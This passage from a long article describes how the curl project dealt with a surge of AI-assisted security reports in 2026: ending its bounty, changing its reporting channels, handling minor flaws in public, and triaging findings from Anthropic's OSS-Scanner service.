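Then, on 15 September, curl received a report of a high-severity flaw, CVE-2026-92392, which Stenberg explained in *A UAF turned RCE*. When a program used curl to upload data over HTTP/2, a malicious server could interrupt the transfer in a way that left curl with a pointer to memory it had already released. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and possibly make curl run it as code. The attack needed an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, so a crash was much more likely than a takeover. But the team considered the flaw serious enough to bring the next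 release forward by two weeks.

Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic found the flaw using its new scanner. The report earned no reward, whereas Stenberg had said in 2024 that a HIGH flaw usually earned almost 5,000 USD.

### Who reports flaws without a reward?

Tong was presumably being paid by her employer, as were several other productive reporters. The security firm Aisle, which sells an AI tool for finding and fixing flaws, reported six of the 18 vulnerabilities published in June. It had also submitted most of the reports waiting for the team in early September, according to *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*.

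Aisle has a commercial reason to do this. In late August Stenberg wrote that tools from OpenAI and Anthropic could find nothing more in curl. Within days, Aisle found six more vulnerabilities. It announced them in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), where it also invites readers to see what its product can find in their own code.

The payments stopped in February 2026, and curl began using Aisle's analyser that same month, according to Aisle (2026). The firm's reports therefore came partly out of a working relationship with the project, which may explain why it also does work that earns no CVEs. In September it sent the developers a list of 160 problems that it had marked as not being vulnerabilities, many of them with fixes attached. Joshua Rogers, who had supported ending the bounty and now works for Aisle, had by then made the fourth-largest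 number of changes to curl's code that year, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] September 25, 2026*.

An engineer at another company, Trail of Bits, spent a week on curl in June as part of a collaboration with OpenAI. The result was a list of 22 issues, one of which the team treated as a vulnerability. The rest were bugs, unclear documentation and a few false alarms.

Aisle (2026) attributes some of the interest in curl to Stenberg's announcement on 11 May that Anthropic's Mythos model had found only one vulnerability in it. Aisle says this set off a wave of research. The announcement may well have attracted firms that wanted to do better than Mythos, but it cannot have started the surge in reports, which was already under way in April.

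Individuals also send reports. Stenberg wrote in the summer that most reports still came from people who had never sent curl anything before, often under a pseudonym. Some of them clearly want the credit. One reporter had told the project about a bug in the way curl checked a server's identity when the server's name began with a dot. The team fixed the bug but thought it too unlikely to matter and refused to give it a CVE. In February 2026 the reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the CVE catalogue. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with the project in June. The report dated from the bounty's last months, so the reporter may have hoped for money too, but by the time of the appeal curl had stopped helping anyone get paid.

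### Why do accurate reports take more work than slop?

Stenberg called the good reports "a better load to suffer under, but a load it is". They let the developers fix real bugs, but the team still has work to do after confirming one, while a false report needs no more work once it has been disproved.

In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that for the reports in the queue he had to verify the claim, judge how serious it was, write a fix, work out when the mistake had entered the code, and write a public advisory. He also had to discuss all this with the finder and the rest of the team. In his October slides, he put the time at "hours to days per issue" and noted that the fix was usually quick once the team had confirmed the flaw. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the problem is and documenting it.

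If each report of a real bug or vulnerability takes one person an eight-hour day, then at eight reports a week, close to 60 percent of them real, the real ones alone would take the team roughly 38 hours a week, almost a full-time job. Most of the team's members had far less time than that for curl.

#### Deciding what counts

The AI tools that find bugs well are still poor at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability. People still have to do this, the hardest part of triage, and they can change their minds. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next release, then decided it was just a bug.

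Many of the reports concern situations that hardly ever occur. curl has hundreds of options, and Stenberg complained in October that AI models try "crazy sequences or option combinations" that no real program is likely to use. The behaviour they find may still be wrong, so the team cannot dismiss the report as an invention and has to consider whether anyone could be harmed. If so, however remote the risk, the resulting CVE means that organisations all over the world have to check whether they are affected and install the update.

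The reports are also far too long. They now normally run to hundreds of lines and often explain the same thing several times. Different people also run the same tools on the same code and send in the same findings, so the team has to read each report closely enough to recognise duplicates.

#### Why not leave them unread?

Some people who object to AI have told Stenberg to ignore these reports. He answered that a vulnerability found with AI endangers curl's users as much as any other. He and a few colleagues also sell support contracts that oblige them to provide secure releases. Refusing to issue CVEs would not help either, because a finder can appeal and someone else may then issue one.

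The team also has to deal with reports as fast as they arrive, or the list of possible flaws keeps growing. Stenberg found that having such a list out of control took a mental toll of its own. In June he apologised to curl's developers for leaving many of their proposed changes unreviewed, explaining in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* that the security reports had kept him too busy.

One of his complaints in January was that reporters rarely help to fix what they find. He repeated it in April, after the payments had ended, writing that very few reporters ever contributed a fix. Aisle was an exception, and by November more reports came with a suggested patch, but the developers usually still had to work out the solution themselves. Money does not seem to have been the main reason reporters rarely helped with fixes.

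#### The strain on the team

Stenberg normally works about 50 hours a week on curl. In late May he was working more than he ever had, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He was also concerned about his colleagues, and thought he might soon have to cut back. He hoped that companies using curl would pay for more developers but did not expect them to.

A month without reports in July brought quick but temporary relief. By 18 September, twenty vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. In October, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded and "brought to the brink" of what they could manage. Almost none of the reports that overloaded them were false in the way that had led him to end the bounty.

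## How does curl receive security reports now?

Since 26 October 2026, curl has taken reports of LOW and MEDIUM severity flaws in its public GitHub issue tracker, and reports of HIGH and CRITICAL ones privately through HackerOne. It doesn't pay for either. The project changed its reporting process four times in nine months to reach this arrangement, and only the first change had to do with ending the bounty.

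### From GitHub back to HackerOne

Since 1 March, curl has again received security reports through HackerOne, but without offering a reward. When it dropped the reward at the start of February, it also moved its reports to GitHub's private reporting feature, which many open-source projects use. The security team assumed the feature would be good enough for curl too, but within a month Stenberg called the move a mistake.

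Several of his fifteen complaints about GitHub concerned bad reports. curl publishes every report once the team has dealt with it, including the wrong ones, but GitHub had no way to publish a rejected report and mark it as invalid. The team could not label reports as AI slop, which made slop hard to count. It also had no place to discuss an abusive reporter privately and no direct way to block someone from within a report. These limits made it harder to use bans and public ridicule, which curl still relied on to discourage careless reporters.

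GitHub emailed the full text of every report to the team, and nobody could switch this off. Stenberg feared that details of an unfixed flaw could leak through these emails. The form also did not let curl enter its own CVE numbers.

Stenberg expected that if curl went back to email, as Patrick Monnerat had suggested in 2025, the team would lose track of which cases were still open. It would also have struggled to publish the rejected ones. Few of GitHub's competitors offered private security reporting. Stenberg concluded that hardly anyone was building good reporting tools for open-source projects that pay no bounty.

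### A month without reports

The next change came because the team could not keep up with security reports, even though AI slop had largely disappeared by the spring and most reports now described something real. On 15 June, Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) that the team had been under huge pressure for about four months and needed a rest.

curl closed its HackerOne form on 1 July and reopened it on 3 August. During that time the team ignored vulnerability reports in its email too, so anyone who found a flaw had to hold on to it until August. The public trackers for ordinary bugs and code changes stayed open. The project also moved its next release back by two weeks, to 2 September, to leave time for a backlog.

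Stenberg agreed that attackers would probably keep looking for flaws in July, while curl was not accepting reports of them. In an emergency, he wrote, the team would "get to read about it in August", or earlier if the finder had a support contract, since paying customers kept their normal service.

Luna Tong's high-severity flaw illustrates the risk. The team confirmed it within hours of her report in September, but if she had found it in early July, she would have had to wait about a month to report it.

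### Why did minor flaws become public?

The relief was brief. Shortly before the 14 October release, the team stopped working on HackerOne reports for a few days so that it could prepare the release without interruption, according to *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*. Daniel Gustafsson had also stepped down from the team.

Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that curl received about ten new reports a day over the following weekend and the days after. In April it had received about eight a week. He had planned to use free time that Saturday to catch up, but instead spent most of the week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing the new reports.

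Stenberg and the security team then decided to handle minor flaws in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that reporters should post LOW and MEDIUM flaws on GitHub from 26 October. Over the previous few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90 percent of submissions were below HIGH severity, so nearly all reports would now be public from the start.

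The developers had already been fixing LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public, but without saying that the fixes were for security. The change also made the report, the debate about the flaw's severity and the draft advisory public.

### Why can't curl ignore LOW reports?

The team had discussed the more drastic step of dismissing every LOW-severity report. Stenberg decided against it because someone who found a real vulnerability could appeal and get a CVE elsewhere, and curl would still have to deal with the flaw.

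Flaws rated LOW can also hurt people. Stenberg estimated in *a CVE dispute* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that libcurl has around thirty billion installations, so even a rare set of conditions may exist in some of them.

Every CVE creates work for the organisations that have to update and for curl's developers, who also copy the fixes into the older versions that Rock-solid curl customers use. For the December release, this meant 43 patches across three versions, according to *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

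The team has responded by raising the standard for LOW severity. It already had an informal category, "lower than LOW", for problems so unlikely to affect anyone that it issues no CVE for them. The bug that a reporter took to MITRE was in this category. The domain name system does not allow names that begin with a dot, so an attacker would usually have needed access to the victim's own machine or network to make such a name resolve to an address.

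In October Stenberg said he would refuse more reports for describing problems that hurt no actual user. He meant both the unlikely option combinations that AI models try and faults that appear every time, which the developer of an affected program would notice immediately.

MITRE's decision in curl's favour suggests that the project can defend a refusal by explaining why the danger is remote. But nobody had appealed one of curl's refusals to MITRE before, and a stricter team will probably face more appeals.

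### How to report a flaw today

A finder should first check that the problem exists in the latest release and that curl's documentation does not already describe it. Under curl's disclosure policy, problems in test code do not count as vulnerabilities. Neither do attacks that depend on tricking someone into running a malicious command, since the attacker could just as well trick them into running something worse. The team closes LOW and MEDIUM reports without action if they concern only releases more than three years old.

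The finder then estimates the severity. LOW or MEDIUM flaws go in the public issue tracker, ideally as a pull request with a fix, while HIGH or CRITICAL flaws and anything the finder is unsure about go to HackerOne. If the team decides that a flaw reported on HackerOne is only LOW or MEDIUM, it closes the report as "informative", makes it public and asks the finder to post it on GitHub. Closing a report this way does not reduce the finder's reputation points on HackerOne, nor does it mean that the team has accepted the flaw as a vulnerability.

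The team still refuses reports by email, because it loses track of them and cannot easily publish them.

#### What should the report contain?

The curl project lets reporters use AI to find flaws. Practically all of them now do, so a ban would leave curl with almost no reporters. But it asks them to explain the problem briefly and clearly "in your own human voice", and not to "lazily paste massive, AI-generated explanations".

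Stenberg gives more detailed advice in *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, a guide on daniel.haxx.se. A human should write the first paragraph and say in a few sentences what the problem is and what harm it can do. Stenberg considers this a "reality-check": anyone who cannot write such a paragraph does not yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. The report should also include:

- a program or script that triggers the flaw, which the developers can later turn into a test
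- the version in which the finder discovered the flaw and, if possible, the earliest version that has it
- a patch, even an imperfect one
- the name the finder wants to see in the credits.

People with several findings should ask the team how it wants to receive them. They should also stay available, because the team may have questions for days, weeks or even months.

Asking reporters to write a paragraph by hand restores a little of the effort that chatbots removed from reporting. Reporters can still generate that paragraph with a chatbot, so the request mainly helps with people who want to be useful but don't know how.

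Whatever the quality of the report, the finder earns no money. According to the policy, curl "never offers rewards for reported vulnerabilities".

### How does the team judge a report?

Someone on the security team first confirms that a human has seen the report. If the team rejects the report after triage, it explains why.

To judge severity, the team considers how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack would be, what access it would require and what damage it could do. It also considers which protocols, platforms and build options the flaw depends on. It does not use CVSS, a common system for scoring flaws numerically, because the team considers it broken. Since the team cannot know how each organisation uses curl, its grade is only a rough guide, and an affected user may reasonably see the flaw as more or less serious.

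The September flaw could let a malicious server run its own code, but the team thought an attack would be extremely difficult to achieve outside a laboratory, so it rated the flaw HIGH rather than CRITICAL. The attack required an upload of the right size and a valid certificate for the server. The attacker also had to know what kind of processor curl was running on and had only about 23 bytes of space for the attack code.

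#### The tags on GitHub

On GitHub, the maintainers use tags to show how far they have got with a report. Stenberg (2026) explained them in *Scrutinize our assessments*:

- vuln:ASSESS means that the report may describe a vulnerability and the team has not yet decided. Anyone can comment.
- vuln:NONE means that the team sees no vulnerability, or a risk too small even for LOW. It treats the problem as just a bug.
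- vuln:LOW means that the team has confirmed a vulnerability of LOW severity.
- vuln:MEDIUM means that the team has confirmed a vulnerability of MEDIUM severity.

A maintainer has to add the first tag by hand. Judging by the early reports, people rarely mention security in their titles, so a maintainer could overlook a vulnerability among the ordinary bugs. Stenberg hoped that others would speak up if this happened. The team will reconsider a verdict if someone argues convincingly against it.

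#### From fix to publication

What happens next depends on the severity.

| Step | LOW or MEDIUM | HIGH or CRITICAL |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join the discussion | Anyone | The reporter and the security team |
| Where developers write the fix | In a public pull request | In a private branch |
| When they add it to curl's main code | As soon as it works | At most 48 hours before the release |
| When outsiders can read the details | Immediately | Around release day |
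| When the CVE record is published | Release day | Release day |
| Reward | None | None |

For a LOW or MEDIUM flaw, the team drafts the advisory in public as well and registers a CVE number before the release, so anyone who follows the project can learn about the flaw early. Most people will find out later, because the tools that warn organisations about new flaws get their information from the CVE database, and curl sends the full record there only on release day.

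The team handled the September flaw under the private procedure. A week before the release, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the flaw's CVE number, its severity and the release date, but no details of how it worked. Administrators could plan for the update without attackers learning what to look for.

curl also has a plan for emergencies that this procedure cannot handle, for instance when a working attack is already in circulation. A member of the security team can declare a major incident and name one person to coordinate the technical work and another to speak for the project.

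### Does public handling help attackers?

It probably helps attackers somewhat. Stenberg conceded that they would get "a slightly longer window of opportunity" at the expense of curl's users, and said he saw no way to avoid this.

The window can last for weeks. By 24 October the team had confirmed thirteen vulnerabilities for the next release, and Stenberg planned to post draft advisories for them on 26 October, 44 days before the release was due on 9 December. Until the release, people who used only official versions would run code with flaws that anyone could read about.

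Under the old practice, attackers could see the fixes just as early, but they had to work out which ones fixed security flaws. The June release contained 276 bug fixes and 18 security fixes, according to daniel.haxx.se. Now a tag identifies the security fixes, and the report often includes a program that triggers the flaw. AI tools can presumably find security fixes without a tag, so leaving them unlabeled may already have been giving less protection, but the new policy still saves attackers a step.

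Several people also warned Stenberg that someone might post a HIGH flaw in public, believing it to be minor. He considered this unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found. A higher severity grade used to earn them more money, and it still brings more attention. AI tools might overstate or understate a flaw's severity. The policy somewhat increases a risk that existed before October, when anyone could already post a serious flaw in public by mistake.

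#### What does curl gain?

Stenberg hoped that handling reports in public would let more people share the work, though he did not claim that each report would require less work. Outsiders can now help decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability, find out when it entered the code, write the fix and check the advisory. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, since people can search the tracker before sending their own.

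Whenever curl announced new CVEs, an "army of AI-using researchers" would run the fixes through their models to look for similar mistakes nearby or for something the fix had missed. Each discovery meant another report and another CVE. If those researchers check a fix before the release, the developers can correct it in time. Operating system makers can also prepare their own updates earlier.

Some of these benefits appeared in the first weeks. In *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, Stenberg wrote that curl had received eight new reports that week and confirmed none. Because the reports were already on GitHub, turning them into ordinary bugs took almost no effort. The new policy had also greatly increased the number of public issues, giving newcomers more problems to work on. By then curl had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year.

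The policy does not fully explain the newcomers, because two days before it took effect, Stenberg had already described a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests over the previous month or so. Some were poor, and he suspected their senders did not understand the changes their AI tools had made. In response, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time.

The extra helpers also need supervision, and in November Stenberg was spending more time than usual reviewing their work. People had also begun to send AI-generated reports of ordinary bugs, usually about situations no user had ever run into. Volunteers submitted fixes for a fair number of these.

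The trade seems reasonable for LOW flaws, which attackers can rarely use and which make up most of the flaws curl confirms. The case is weaker for MEDIUM flaws because they are easier to exploit, and a detailed public report may help an attacker work out what other conditions an attack needs.

### Forty-five findings in one email

The new procedure had its first big test on 5 November, when curl received an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". It came from OSS-Scanner, a free service that uses Anthropic's AI models to search important open-source software for vulnerabilities.

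Anthropic started OSS-Scanner because people could not check its models' findings fast enough. Over six months, the models found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects, but Anthropic's staff could review only about 6,000, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Projects that opt in get their findings immediately, without human review, so maintainers check them themselves, as they did with unsolicited AI slop.

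Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, according to its documentation. curl's maintainers had just said that they were overloaded. In *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg explained that he still thought joining could be useful because Anthropic had found the HIGH flaw in September. He also reasoned that if curl had not asked for these findings, other people with AI tools would probably have sent them one at a time. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, applied at the end of October.

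OSS-Scanner had rated one of the 45 findings MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 on GitHub over several days to spare the team, and each started with the vuln:ASSESS tag. By 18 November, when Stenberg published the results, the maintainers had reached an initial verdict on all of them:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all LOW | 5 | 11% |
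| Just a bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The five included the finding that OSS-Scanner had rated MEDIUM, which the team lowered to LOW. In the case of the completely wrong finding, curl's behavior was already correct, and the proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

Forty-one of the 45 findings, or 91 percent, identified something worth fixing. Stenberg considered the reports high-quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The share of vulnerabilities was lower than in curl's other reports from 2026, but the comparison is not quite fair because the team had just raised its standard for LOW-severity vulnerabilities. A few months earlier, it might have classed some of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities.

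The reports still took a lot of work. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a long report and write the fix. On 18 November, eleven of the bugs still had no fix, and nobody had yet looked at the 23 ordinary bugs.

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report took at least 1.5 person-hours to check. At that rate, checking the scanner's 45 findings would take about 68 person-hours, or 14 for each confirmed vulnerability. During the period of AI slop, when only one report in 20 was genuine, the same rate gives 30 person-hours for each genuine report. By this rough comparison, the scanner's findings were a better use of the team's time, though all five vulnerabilities were minor and many of the bugs were unlikely ever to affect anyone. Stenberg wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, curl could reasonably reconsider taking part.

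A second batch of 25 findings, all rated LOW, arrived in the first week of December. The team put them aside until after the release on 9 December. If it judges them as it judged the first 45, it will confirm about three as vulnerabilities and class about twenty as bugs. In his email of 5 December, Stenberg wrote that curl was still getting many vulnerability reports, but that they had become harder to count now that most went straight to GitHub. He did not say whether curl would stay in the programme.
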